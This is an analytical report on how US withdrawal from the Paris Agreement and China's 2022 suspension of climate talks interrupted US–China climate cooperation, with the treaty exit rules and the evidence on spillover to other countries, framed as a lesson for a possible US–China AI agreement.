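# How political shocks and rivalry have interrupted US–China climate cooperation, and what this implies for a two-power AI agreement

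## Climate agreements between the United States and China before 2017

The United States and China are the two largest emitters of greenhouse gases, and between 2013 and 2016 they made a series of climate agreements. They formed a joint working group, announced national targets together, issued presidential statements, and on the same day joined the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which each country sets and reports its own emissions target. Since 2017 the cooperation has stopped and restarted more than once. New US administrations announced withdrawals from the Paris Agreement in 2017 and 2025, and China halted climate talks in 2022 because of a dispute over Taiwan. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on artificial intelligence (AI), so the climate record may now help in judging how long an AI agreement between them would be likely to last.

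### Why the two countries mattered

China produced 29.5% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 and the United States 11.1%, according to EU data in Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026). Their combined share was 40.6%, compared with 8.3% for India, the third-largest emitter. The European Commission's *GHG emissions of all world countries* (2026) gives a world total of 54.1 billion tonnes, counting other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that would cause the same warming. China and the United States therefore emitted about 22 billion tonnes together.

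A deal between the United States and China also mattered because the two had disagreed for two decades over how long China could go without an emissions target of its own, and that dispute had held up everyone else. The UN climate convention (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty under which governments later made the Paris Agreement, states that rich countries should take the lead. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding cuts for industrialised countries and none for China. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against any agreement of that kind, Bill Clinton never submitted the protocol for approval, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. After that, no climate treaty had much chance in Washington unless China took on a target too, and China had little reason to do so while the United States, the largest historical emitter, stayed outside.

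### What they built, 2013 to 2016

Wang and Bland, in *Four lessons from 30 years of US-China climate cooperation*, trace the two governments' contacts back to a joint forum on environment and development in 1997 and a ten-year energy and environment framework in 2008. In 2013, more senior officials became involved and the pace increased.

On 13 April 2013 the United States and China created the Climate Change Working Group, a government channel for scheduled talks between officials on climate change. Its founding text, published in China Daily's *Joint China-US Statement on Climate Change* (2013), put Todd Stern, the US climate envoy, and Xie Zhenhua, a vice chairman of China's planning agency, in charge. The group was to take stock of existing cooperation, look for new projects and report to the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a regular high-level meeting of the two governments. The U.S.-China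 Climate Change Working Group (2014) reported that it had started five projects in July 2013, including one on emissions from heavy vehicles. By 2015 its projects included carbon capture, forests, industrial boilers and low-carbon cities.

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met in 2013 at Sunnylands, an estate in California, and agreed there to work on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of very potent greenhouse gases. (The Sunnylands statement of 2023 has its name from the same place.) The larger step came in Beijing on 12 November 2014, when the two presidents published their targets together in the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014):

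- The United States intended to bring its emissions 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and to make best efforts to reach 28%.
- China intended its CO2 emissions to peak around 2030, and to make best efforts to peak earlier. It also intended to raise the share of non-fossil fuels in its primary energy use to around 20% by 2030.

The US target specifies the size of an emissions cut, while China's specifies the date by which its emissions should peak and leaves open how high that peak may be. Still, China had never before agreed to a peak. The White House's *FACT SHEET* of the same day estimates that US emissions would have to fall by 2.3–2.8% a year after 2020, about double the earlier pace. It also estimates that China would have to build 800–1,000 gigawatts of nuclear, wind, solar and other zero-emission capacity, more than the capacity of all its coal plants at the time.

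Neither target depended on the other, and the announcement has no clause that frees either country if the other falls short. Each government stated what it had decided to do at home, and they published their decisions together because they hoped to draw other countries in. This was parallel action, where each side carries out its own plan whether or not the other complies. Wang and Bland credit the deal to quiet work by Xie and the US Secretary of State, John Kerry. They add that each government could present it as a win, with China pointing to its air-pollution reforms and the United States to its leadership.

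A year later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (Obama and Xi, 2015) listed the domestic policies behind the targets. The main US policy was the Clean Power Plan, a regulation meant to cut CO2 emissions from power stations to 32% below the 2005 level by 2030. China promised to cut its CO2 emissions per unit of GDP by 60–65% from 2005 to 2030 and planned to open a national emissions trading system in 2017. Obama reaffirmed a $3 billion pledge to the Green Climate Fund, which finances projects in developing countries, and China put ¥20 billion into its own fund for the same purpose. The two presidents also backed a common system of reporting and review for the coming treaty, with flexibility for developing countries that needed it.

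Some of the bilateral language went almost unchanged into the Paris treaty. In 2014 the two presidents qualified the old principle that rich and poor countries have different responsibilities by adding the phrase "in light of different national circumstances". Article 2 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* uses the same phrase, with "the" added before "light". This wording let both sides move away from a fixed list of which countries had duties.

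On 31 March 2016, the United States and China announced that they would both sign the Paris Agreement on 22 April and then take their "respective domestic steps" to join it. *Joint Statement by President Obama and President Xi Jinping of China* (Obama and Xi, 2016) called the two countries' climate work an "enduring legacy" of their partnership. On 3 September, in Hangzhou, both governments handed their instruments of acceptance or ratification to the UN Secretary-General.

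That joint entry brought the agreement much closer to taking effect, which required at least 55 countries with at least 55% of global emissions. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2016), members accounted for around 40% of emissions once the two had joined. If both had stayed out, countries with roughly nine-tenths of the rest of the world's emissions would have had to join. The agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, four days before the US presidential election.

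In 2016, the United States and China expected their climate cooperation to continue. The White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) lists plans for a summit of low-carbon cities in Boston and a ministerial meeting on clean energy in China, both in 2017, and for technical exchanges on mid-century emissions strategies.

### How binding each piece was

The United States made these commitments in different legal forms, which determine what a later president must do to end them.

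| Commitment | Form in US law | Who approved it for the United States | What it takes to end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working group (2013), joint announcement (2014), presidential statements (2015, 2016) | Joint statement | The president or senior officials | Nothing formal |
| Paris Agreement | Executive agreement | The president alone | Written notice and a waiting period |
| Climate convention (1992) | Treaty | The president, with two-thirds of the senators voting | Written notice and a waiting period |

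The 2014 joint statement recorded what the two governments planned to do. Its wording ("intends", "best efforts", "hope") created no legal duty, so a later leader who disagreed could abandon the plans without formally withdrawing.

An executive agreement is an international commitment that a US president makes without a Senate vote and that a later president can end alone. The United States joined the Paris Agreement this way, but the term describes only how it joined. Under international law the Paris Agreement is a treaty, and its procedural duties bind both the United States and China.

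The Senate approved the 1992 convention in October of that year. Senate approval is hard to win, but in practice it has done little to stop presidents from withdrawing from treaties. The US Constitution has no rule for how the country leaves a treaty, and presidents have done it on their own. Jimmy Carter ended the US defence treaty with Taiwan this way, with effect from 1980.

Obama's negotiators avoided a Senate vote because they would have lost it. Approving a treaty takes a two-thirds majority, and Republicans held 54 of the 100 seats in 2015. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had also written in 1992 that any later agreement with emissions targets and timetables would have to come back to the Senate. The Paris text therefore had to be one that a president could accept under his existing authority.

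The Paris Agreement's wording let the United States join without a new Senate vote. Article 2 describes the agreement as "enhancing the implementation of the Convention", which ties it to a treaty the Senate had already approved. Under Article 4.2, each party "shall" prepare, communicate and maintain a national target (a nationally determined contribution, or NDC) that it "intends to achieve". Each party must also pursue domestic measures aimed at its target, but missing the target is not in itself a breach. Under Article 4.4, rich countries "should" make economy-wide cuts. The final draft in Paris used "shall", and the US delegation refused to accept the text until the word changed, because a binding duty to cut emissions would have required a Senate vote. Obama's officials also maintained that the 2025 target was achievable "under existing law", without a new statute from Congress.

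The alternative was probably another agreement like Kyoto, with a stronger text but without the United States. But this approach left the US side of the bargain dependent on regulations and on the will of whoever was president. This weakness was visible even before a change of government, when the Supreme Court temporarily blocked the Clean Power Plan in February 2016. Davenport (2016), reporting for the *New York Times* on the day the two presidents promised to sign the Paris Agreement, described the plan as the main means of meeting the US target and noted doubts that the country could now meet it.

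### The exit rule in Article 28

The Paris Agreement does make a country wait before it can leave. Under Article 28 a party may give written notice of withdrawal only after the agreement has been in force for that party for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect one year after the UN receives the notice, or later if the notice names a later date. For the United States the sum is short:

- entry into force: 4 November 2016
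- earliest possible notice: 4 November 2019
- earliest possible exit: 4 November 2020

That last date fell one day after the 2020 presidential election, so a president who took office in January 2017 and wanted to leave at once would have to keep the United States in the agreement for most of a four-year term. According to the timeline kept by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the United States gave notice and left on the earliest dates allowed.

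The Paris Agreement's protection against withdrawal is weaker than the initial four-year wait suggests. The three-year bar on giving notice applies only at the start of a country's membership. After that, withdrawal takes one year's notice, which any president can complete within a term. There was also a faster way out from the beginning, because Article 28 treats a country that leaves the climate convention as having left the Paris Agreement too. The convention has the same three-year bar and one-year wait, but its bar for the United States had expired in the 1990s, so even in 2017 a president willing to leave both could have done so in about a year.

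A withdrawal is a formal exit from a treaty by written notice. The treaty sets a waiting period, so the start and effective dates are known, and the country remains a party in between. A suspension is an announced halt to talks that follows no legal procedure and has no fixed end. Either government could suspend the working group at any time and without notice, because the 2013 statement has no term, notice period or clause on how the group closes. It also sets no date by which suspended talks must resume.

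### Domestic turnover and issue linkage

Domestic turnover, one of two kinds of event that have damaged cooperation since 2017, is a change of government or governing coalition that reverses a country's position on an agreement. In this record it has happened only in the United States, since China has had one ruling party throughout and one leader since before the working group met. An early warning came in 2014, when Mitch McConnell, who was about to become Senate majority leader, called the Beijing deal an "unrealistic plan" (Chicago Sun-Times, *U.S., China unveil climate change pact*). He objected to the deal itself, so better relations with China would not have answered his objection.

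Issue linkage occurs when a government makes cooperation on one subject depend on the other side's conduct on another. It can interrupt climate cooperation even if neither government has changed its mind about climate. In 2013 the two governments hoped that climate work would "build mutual trust and respect" and make other cooperation easier, but disputes on other subjects can also make climate cooperation harder. On 31 March 2016, in remarks printed in the public papers of the Obama administration (2016), Xi spoke of handling disputes on the basis of respect for each other's "core interests", a phrase that in Chinese diplomacy covers Taiwan above all. He then welcomed the new climate statement, without making either a condition of the other. Wang and Bland, writing in 2024, judge that it had become harder in recent years to keep climate separate from the two countries' disputes, including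 those over security, trade and technology.

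## The first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, 2017 to 2021

Donald Trump became president on 20 January 2017. Within three months he had dropped much of US climate policy, although he had not yet announced what he would do about the Paris Agreement. By early April, according to Dialogue Earth's *As the US steps back, China must step up on climate leadership*, the State Department had no senior climate official left to deal with counterparts from China or other countries. When the head of the UN climate secretariat visited Washington in February, nobody in the administration met her. Trump's March budget proposed ending all funding for international climate programmes, and on 28 March he ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to reconsider the Clean Power Plan, on which the US target mainly depended. Also in April, Asia Society's *U.S.-China Climate Relations* described the period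 of national climate cooperation between the two countries as over.

### From the announcement to the return

On 1 June 2017, Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement and try to negotiate its way back in on better terms. According to the White House transcript, he said the country would stop carrying out its national target and stop paying into the Green Climate Fund as of that day. The United States had paid $1 billion of the $3 billion that Obama had pledged to the fund.

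Most of Trump's reasons for withdrawing concerned cost. He cited a consultancy's estimate that compliance could cost 2.7 million American jobs by 2025, and said the agreement would reduce warming by two-tenths of a degree by 2100. He also raised concerns about legal liability and lost sovereignty. He repeatedly mentioned China, saying it could raise its emissions for another 13 years and build hundreds of coal plants while the United States could not. He also said that 14 days of Chinese emissions would cancel out the cuts the United States expected to achieve in 2030.

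The thirteen years run from 2017 to 2030, the year by which China had said its CO2 emissions would peak, so Trump was objecting to the 2014 bargain itself. But the treaty has no rule about coal plants in either country, and John Kerry pointed out in remarks carried by Democracy Now! that Trump could have lowered the US target and stayed in. The withdrawal was a case of domestic turnover, with very little issue linkage. Trump complained about other countries' trade practices, but he did not offer to stay in return for trade concessions, and he did not mention Taiwan.

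The renegotiation never happened. France, Germany and Italy immediately rejected the idea, and China and India said they would keep to the agreement. Climate Analytics' *FACT CHECK* of the speech found no political will anywhere to reopen the text.

The formal steps came much later, because the treaty's exit rule barred any notice before November 2019. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program gives the dates:

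| Date | Step | Days since the announcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 June 2017 | Trump announces the withdrawal | 0 |
| 4 November 2019 | The United States notifies the UN | 886 |
| 4 November 2020 | The withdrawal takes effect | 1,252 |
| 20 January 2021 | Joe Biden accepts the agreement on his first day in office | 1,329 |
| 19 February 2021 | The United States is a party again | 1,359 |

The United States was outside the Paris Agreement for 107 days, about 8% of the time between announcing its withdrawal and rejoining. For the rest of that period it was still a member but had publicly stopped trying to meet its target, so counting only the days outside the agreement would miss nearly all of the interruption.

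Rejoining did not require a Senate vote either, and membership takes effect 30 days after a country deposits its formal acceptance. In April 2021 Biden set a new target of cutting US emissions to 50–52% below their 2005 level by 2030.

### What happened to the channels between the two governments

No exit rule protected the bilateral work. Wagner and Zou, in *What's next for US-China climate cooperation?*, took stock in November 2017, and Barnes, Dai and Luh (2020), in *How the US and China Could Renew Cooperation on Climate Change*, did so again at the end of Trump's term. Together they give this picture:

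| Channel | What happened after January 2017 |
| --- | --- |
| Cabinet-level dialogues | Climate left the agenda; trade and North Korea took its place |
| Climate Change Working Group (2013) | Ended |
| Ten-Year Framework on energy and environment (2008) | Discontinued |
| US–China cities meeting, planned for Boston in 2017 | Boston's mayor cancelled it for lack of federal support, then announced an international meeting instead |
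| Green ports initiative | The US Environmental Protection Agency co-hosted a meeting in Tianjin in May 2017 |
| Energy Efficiency Forum | Held its eighth meeting in Denver in October 2017 |
| EcoPartnerships (pairs of local bodies and firms) | Announced three new partnerships in October 2017 |
| Clean Energy Research Center (2009) | Workshops ran on in 2017; no sign of new studies by December 2020 |

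The political channels ended first. The working group had reported to the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, which Trump and Xi replaced with a new set of dialogues in April 2017. It also depended on senior officials wanting to meet. Beijing did not press for climate talks either. Wagner and Zou, both former officials, expected Chinese leaders to focus on stabilizing the wider relationship. However, one of the new dialogues listed "addressing climate change issues" among its areas of cooperation in September 2017.

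The technical programmes lasted longer, partly because most had work plans that covered several years. The Clean Energy Research Center had a budget for 2016–2020, and each government paid only its own researchers, so critics in Washington had no transfer to China to attack. A programme could also survive if its managers described it as energy work. The centre's research included coal, and industry groups told the Washington Examiner that officials had confirmed the centre and other joint projects would stay intact (*Trump's clean energy agenda fueled by Chinese coal*). When Rick Perry, the US energy secretary, visited Beijing in June 2017, days after the Rose Garden speech, he named nuclear power and carbon capture as opportunities for more joint work.

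Wagner and Zou predicted that most programmes would continue until their funding ended, and that seems to be roughly what happened. Nobody replaced the programmes as they wound down. Joanna Lewis, who has written a book on clean-energy partnerships with China, told China Daily that the two countries signed no new agreement for several years under Trump.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the change of president alone. Barnes and colleagues also blame the trade war, US measures that made joint academic research harder, and China's conduct in Hong Kong and Xinjiang and on intellectual property. A different US president would have faced some of those disputes too. The timing still suggests that the change of president was the main cause, at least for the political channels, because climate had disappeared from the high-level agenda by the end of 2017, before the trade war began in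 2018.

### Who stepped in

California did the most to keep an American partner available to Beijing. Its governor, Jerry Brown, called the announcement "insane" and within a week of it was in China, where he met President Xi. The World Economic Forum's *Why China and California are trying to work on climate change* (2017) describes a climate institute launched during the visit at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which planned to work on policy and research clean coal, transport, buildings and renewable energy. California's energy commission also wanted joint business incubators. The state had already signed a memorandum with China's planning agency in 2013, as Wang and Bland note, and by late 2017 it had well over a dozen cooperative agreements with Chinese bodies. Wagner and Zou expected other states to follow, and named Washington State, which already worked with China on clean energy.

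Such agreements could carry research and exchanges of officials, but they could not replace a national commitment. The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, California produces well under a tenth of US emissions, and no governor can file a national target. The same limit applied to We Are Still In, a coalition of American cities, states and businesses that formed after the announcement and registered its support for the Paris Agreement with the UN. Private donors covered a small part of the lost US funding. Bloomberg Philanthropies offered $15 million to the UN climate secretariat, which had received about $4 million a year from the US, but no foundation offered to replace the $2 billion that the Green Climate Fund would no longer receive.

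In September 2017 the EU, Canada and China convened a meeting of climate ministers in Montreal to strengthen support for the Paris Agreement. Until then, China had mostly reacted to an agenda set in Washington. A 2017 commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reported that China and the EU were working out a partnership to replace the one between Obama and Xi.

The EU and China had a joint climate statement ready for their Brussels summit on 2 June 2017, the day after Trump's speech, but a trade dispute kept them from issuing it until July 2018. So replacing the US with the EU as China's partner did not remove the risk that disputes over other issues would hold up climate cooperation.

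### Whether the exit spread to other countries

Many observers feared that other states would also drop their commitments and that the agreement would collapse. *Disapproval of Climate Policy Dismantlement* (2023), a study of public opinion in 38 countries, describes this fear. The record of other treaties gave some basis for it. A count of multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2004 found that only 3.5% had lost any member by withdrawal, but those treaties had lost eight members on average.

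Pickering, McGee and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of the US retreat from the Paris Agreement*, chose the Kyoto Protocol as a closer precedent. US absence damaged the protocol. Australia cited that absence as a main argument for staying out, and Canada gave it as one reason for leaving in 2011. Russia, whose membership the protocol then needed to take effect, extracted concessions for joining.

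They expected less damage to the Paris Agreement than to Kyoto, partly because of circumstances and partly because of the treaty's design. The agreement was already in force, so Russia could not trade its ratification for concessions as it had with Kyoto. Renewable energy had become much cheaper, and China and India had their own reasons to cut coal use, such as health and energy security. The US share of world CO2 emissions had fallen from 22% in 1997 to 14% in 2015. Most importantly, Paris targets are not binding, so members had less reason to leave than Canada, which quit Kyoto to avoid breaching a binding target.

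That last point cuts both ways. If staying is cheap, a reluctant government can remain a member and do less, and Pickering and colleagues thought this more likely than a run of exits. They listed the candidates:

- Turkey's president said his country might not ratify, and cited the loss of US climate finance.
- Indonesia and Saudi Arabia were reportedly having second thoughts, though both then joined the other G20 members except the United States in calling the agreement "irreversible".
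- Russia was delaying its ratification.
- Australia stayed in but was not adopting the policies it needed to meet its target.

The prediction about exits held. Russia joined in 2019 and Turkey in 2021. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews the exit terms of the Paris Agreement, finds that no country except the United States has used the agreement's withdrawal article. The European Commission had also given countries a reason to stay by announcing in February 2018 that it would sign no trade agreements with countries that had not ratified.

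Lower ambition is much harder to detect, because nobody can observe the targets that countries would have set if the United States had stayed. One way round this is to simulate them. Sælen, Hovi and colleagues, in *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement* (2020), built a computer model with 162 actors, the EU counting as one, in which each actor sets a new target every five years. In simplified form the rule is:

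*target = own willingness + r × (what others promise + what others have delivered) / 2*

The model bases a country's own willingness on its first national target. It weights other countries' promises by their share of emissions and by their credibility, which starts at zero and rises as reviews confirm that they have kept their promises. The reciprocity parameter, r, runs from 0 to 1. With r at 0.5, a country raises its own target by half a percentage point when others contribute one point more. With r at 0, it ignores what others contribute, which is purely parallel action.

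Sælen and colleagues ran the model with no US exit, with an exit lasting one presidential term that delayed US cuts by four years, and with a two-term exit that delayed them by ten. They tried more than a million combinations of settings. When countries ignored one another, the exit had little effect beyond the United States. When reciprocity was very high, a two-term exit delayed zero global emissions by around a decade, and in a fairly optimistic run the cuts lost in other countries exceeded those lost in the United States after about 20 years.

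They also counted the runs that stayed within an emissions budget for 2 °C of warming. Where countries never weakened a target, 0.64% of runs did so with no exit, 0.33% with a one-term exit and 0.12% with a two-term exit. These are shares of the settings tried and can't be read as probabilities, because nobody knows which settings are realistic, but the drop by about half for a single term is large.

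The model shows how far the damage would spread if countries respond to each other, but its results depend on r, which cannot be observed. Many economic models of climate policy assume that when one country does more, others do less, which would make r negative, but Sælen and colleagues excluded negative values. They also left out states, cities and companies, and assumed that Trump's successor would rejoin at once and restore Obama's level of effort. Biden did so, but the model does not allow for a second exit like the one that began in 2025.

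In September 2020, six weeks before the US exit took effect, Xi announced that China would aim for carbon neutrality by 2060. The timing suggests that China was not closely matching US effort, but this evidence is weak because Biden was ahead in the polls and Beijing may have been preparing for his arrival.

Houser, Larsen and Greenstone (2023), in *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, compared the targets that countries filed with projections that the International Energy Agency had published before those targets existed, and treated the difference as the cut each country had pledged. For every ton the United States pledged to cut in 2030, the rest of the world pledged 3.9 tons in the first round of targets and 2.5 to 3.0 tons in the updated round of 2020–21. Biden's new target made the US pledge much larger, so the lower ratio does not mean that other countries retreated. The EU and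 China were among the first major emitters to announce updated targets, in 2020, before the United States had rejoined the agreement.

Houser and colleagues take their ratio as a sign that US pledges can lead other countries to make their own. The ratio is consistent with that, but a ratio of two totals cannot show that one caused the other. It would also be high if other countries had domestic reasons to act. The figures also count promises, not emissions.

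Van Coppenolle (2025), in *The Power of Peers*, tested influence between countries more directly. For up to 142 countries, she examined whether the first-round targets of a country's peers helped predict its second-round target, after controlling for its own first target, income, democracy, fossil-fuel revenues and vulnerability to climate change. Targets moved closer together among neighbours, among countries with similar levels of democracy and, less clearly, among countries that vote alike at the UN. They moved apart among countries with similar incomes. Being in the same negotiating group made no detectable difference. Only the result for neighbours held up in all her checks. A country's own first target still strongly predicted its second.

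This suggests that r is above zero for some countries and some peers, but it provides little evidence about the US exit. Van Coppenolle presents her findings as correlations, and her peer averages use first-round targets, so they include the US target that Obama set and don't reflect Trump's disowning it.

Some experimental evidence also exists, but it concerns public opinion and the later US exit. In Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026), Arias and Bassan-Nygate describe a survey experiment in Argentina. Telling some respondents that the United States was leaving hardly changed support for the Paris Agreement, but raising the possibility that Argentina itself might leave reduced it. Argentines seem to have taken their cue from their own government more than from Washington, though Argentina is one country and governments do not always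 follow their publics.

The feared cascade of exits did not happen. It is still unclear whether other countries set weaker targets than they otherwise would have, and none of these methods can answer that question.

### Whether the treaty was better off without an unwilling member

Some scholars argued in 2017 that the US exit might even help the agreement. Luke Kemp, whose case Pickering and colleagues summarise, argued that because Trump was dismantling US climate policy anyway, the treaty would lose the American emissions cuts whether or not the United States stayed. Staying would let it obstruct decisions that the members take by consensus, while leaving might provoke others into doing more. A commentary republished by LSE argued that the announcement had if anything strengthened international support for the agreement. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf, in *United States non-cooperation and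 the Paris agreement* (2018), argued that US behaviour did not undermine other countries' targets, because those rested on domestic politics. They were more worried about the loss of US climate finance.

A model by Detlef Sprinz and colleagues (2018) gives Kemp some support. In the model, the absence of US leadership seriously constrained small clubs of ambitious countries. Without that leadership, it mattered less whether the United States was a possible follower or a laggard.

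However, the US withdrawal mostly failed to provoke greater effort from other countries. India's prime minister did promise to go beyond the agreement, but EU officials declined to raise their target to make up for the United States. No remaining member of the Kyoto Protocol had raised its target for that reason after the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, either. Pickering and colleagues add that governments want assurance from one another even when they have domestic reasons to act, which is why the United States and China made a deal before Paris. Curtin's *The Paris Climate Agreement versus the Trump Effect* argues that US deregulation made fossil-fuel investment more attractive worldwide, and that the withdrawal gave other governments "moral and political cover" and used up goodwill in the negotiations.

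Kemp's proposition was never properly tested, because the exit rule kept an unwilling United States in the agreement until November 2020. The parties adopted most of the treaty's detailed rules at their 2018 conference, with a US delegation present. Pickering and colleagues had already seen signs in 2017 that career US diplomats were willing to be constructive. The obstruction Kemp feared was therefore milder than it might have been, which weakens the case for wanting the United States out. No one can cleanly separate the effect of the exit from that of the domestic rollback either, because they came within months of each other.

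The US return to the agreement in February 2021 did not fully restore its earlier relationship with China. According to Wang and Bland, Chinese negotiators cited the withdrawal as a reason to doubt American promises when Kerry, by then Biden's climate envoy, visited China in 2021 and 2023.

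## China's suspension of climate talks in 2022 and of nuclear talks in 2024

Chinese negotiators agreed to work with Kerry within three months of Biden's inauguration, despite any doubts about American promises. Kerry met Xie Zhenhua, by then China's climate envoy, in Shanghai on 15 and 16 April 2021. Their *U.S.-China Joint Statement Addressing the Climate Crisis* (U.S. Department of State, 2021) contains three short-term commitments. Each country would write a long-term strategy for net-zero emissions before COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow that November. Both would also direct more of their investment in developing countries towards renewable energy and phase down hydrofluorocarbons.

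In Glasgow, on 10 November 2021, they surprised most observers with a second and more detailed text. The main plans in the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021) were these:

- China would draw up a national plan to control methane, a potent greenhouse gas, before COP27 in November 2022, and the two sides would hold a meeting on methane in the first half of that year.
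- China would phase down coal use during its five-year plan for 2026–2030.
- Both countries would announce their 2035 targets in 2025.
- A new working group on climate action in the 2020s would "meet regularly" and could bring in technical experts, local governments and companies.

The declaration phrases nearly all of this as intention. Bernice Lee of Chatham House, a British think tank, noted in China Dialogue's *Roundtable* that it came with no new emissions targets. Much of its practical value therefore depended on the working group, for which the text set no starting date, budget or procedure for closing it. Xie had said in an interview that the group would first meet in the first half of 2022, according to China-US Focus. It did not, and by August 2022 officials were preparing a first meeting for September, according to Climate Home News' *US-China climate working group cancelled after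 Pelosi’s Taiwan visit*.

Xie's team and Kerry's met 31 times by video and four times in person in one year. But the group meant to replace the one lost under Trump had still not met, so the cooperation depended mostly on the two envoys, who were in their seventies and had known each other for decades.

### Whether climate could stand apart

A week after Biden took office, Kerry had described climate as a "critical standalone issue". He also said that disputes over intellectual property, market access and the South China Sea would "never be traded" for anything on climate, Terra Daily reported. In other words, the United States would make no concessions on other issues to get climate cooperation, and China should not withhold that cooperation because of them.

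Beijing rejected this almost at once. Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that cooperation in particular areas was unlike flowers that bloom in a greenhouse in winter, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Kerry bets on setting aside confrontation with China to combat climate change*. Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated the point to Kerry by video link on 1 September 2021, while Kerry was in Tianjin for climate talks. According to the official Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), Wang said the Americans wanted climate to be an "oasis" in the relationship, but an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later turn to desert too. He said climate cooperation could not be separated from the overall state of relations.

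Wang also set two conditions: the United States should stop treating China as a threat and a rival, and it should respond to demands that Beijing had presented that summer. Those demands included three "bottom lines", one of which concerned sovereignty and so covered Taiwan.

The disagreement was partly about bargaining power. When climate is negotiated separately, the side that wants cooperation more can get it without making concessions in other areas, whereas linking climate to the whole relationship lets the other side ask for such concessions. Separate talks suited Kerry's government, which had made climate a priority and wanted Chinese commitments. Linkage suited Wang's government, which had less to ask for on climate and much to ask for on Taiwan, trade and technology.

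Axios (2021) took Wang's statement as a sign that Kerry would struggle to obtain new commitments. But China agreed to the Glasgow declaration ten weeks later, although the wider relationship had hardly improved. So Wang had kept open the option of stopping cooperation later, rather than setting a precondition for each new climate deal. China used that option when it suspended climate talks eleven months after the Tianjin meeting.

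### The eight measures of August 2022

On 28 July 2022 Biden and Xi spoke by telephone and told their officials to keep working on climate, according to Echo Xie, in *China's decision to halt climate change cooperation with US over Taiwan row*. Five days later Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taipei. China claims Taiwan as its territory and objects to official contacts with its government. No American politician of Pelosi's rank had visited since Newt Gingrich, then Speaker, in 1997.

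China responded with large military exercises and fired missiles over the island. On 5 August it also published a list, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). The first three items cancelled military contacts:

1. talks between theatre commanders, the senior officers in charge of forces in a region;
2. the Defense Policy Coordination Talks between defence officials;
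3. meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which deal with safety at sea.

The other five suspended cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, drug control and, eighth and last on the list, climate change. The ministry gave no conditions for resuming any of them.

Biden had not sent Pelosi and had no legal power to stop her, because Congress is a separate branch of government, but Beijing did not accept that as an excuse. *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (Shattuck 2026) describes Beijing's message as tying progress in the whole relationship to US support for Taiwan, whether or not the president controls what Congress does. Kerry lost the climate talks even though he had kept all his promises to Xie. The channel is harder to protect because people outside it can endanger it.

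Yao Lixia of the National University of Singapore told S&P Global that the word "suspension" implied the climate talks would probably resume, and Zhu Feng of Nanjing University also expected the measures to be short-lived. They were roughly right about climate. But China had also "suspended" cooperation on drug control, which took more than a year to resume, so the word alone was a poor guide to how long a break would last.

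### Why Beijing put climate on the list

The ministry said only that the list was a response to the visit, so its reasons for choosing these items have to be inferred. Shattuck argues that Beijing picked areas of cooperation whose loss would hurt the United States more than China. He singles out drug control and climate. Washington wanted China to act against the trade in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and climate was another of Biden's priorities. Joanna Lewis of Georgetown University gave a similar explanation at the time, telling E&E News that China was looking for a signal that would "actually sting".

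The working group's planned agenda supports this. Of the four subjects that China cut off, three (methane, electricity and forests) were thought to be American priorities, according to Climate Home News, while China had pushed for the fourth, action by cities.

China also lost little by suspending climate talks, since each country could keep cutting emissions without them. Deborah Seligsohn of Villanova University, a former US diplomat, told Deccan Herald that she did not think international negotiations were the main reason either country was cutting emissions. A public backlash in China was unlikely too. Vision of Humanity cites a 2021 poll in which only 20% of people in China saw climate change as a major threat over the next 20 years, less than half the world average. The poll is only weak evidence, though, since Chinese foreign policy does not follow opinion polls closely.

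And the step was easy to reverse, because Xie and Kerry could resume with a telephone call.

China also left trade off the list, which fits the same pattern. When Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office in Vilnius in 2021, China blocked Lithuanian goods and pressed German companies to stop buying from the country. Lithuania's economy is small, so China could do this with little harm to its own. Goods trade between China and the United States reached a record of about $690 billion in 2022, and cutting it off would have badly damaged Chinese exporters.

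*China suspends climate talks with US* (Hou, 2022) reports another explanation from an unnamed expert at an international non-profit, who said that any cooperation depends on political trust and that Pelosi's visit had destroyed it. On this view, Beijing was not choosing a pressure point, and cooperation in every field would have suffered. The trade figures and the continued private contact between the envoys count against that. Some trust was surely lost, but this doesn't explain why China stopped some things and kept others.

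The journalist Andrew Revkin suspected that Beijing wanted to avoid discussing its surge in approvals of new coal plants, and argued in *China's Climate Cutoff* that the suspension let it do so. Avoiding that discussion may have been a welcome side effect, but it cannot explain the other seven measures, and by COP27 in November, Xie was already defending the new plants to reporters as the most efficient in the world, S&P Global (2022) reported.

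Thom Woodroofe, a former climate diplomat at the Asia Society Policy Institute, saw a change of policy. He wrote that Beijing had once accepted climate as an oasis but had now given in to people who thought only about geopolitics. Li Shuo of Greenpeace East Asia also worried that China was giving up the separate "lane" the two countries had kept for cooperation. Yet Zhao and Wang had been rejecting a separate lane since early 2021, and John Podesta, who had advised Obama on climate, remembered less formal pauses in earlier years. Beijing's refusal to keep cooperation separate was therefore older than the suspension, but 2022 was when it began applying that principle to climate openly and by name.

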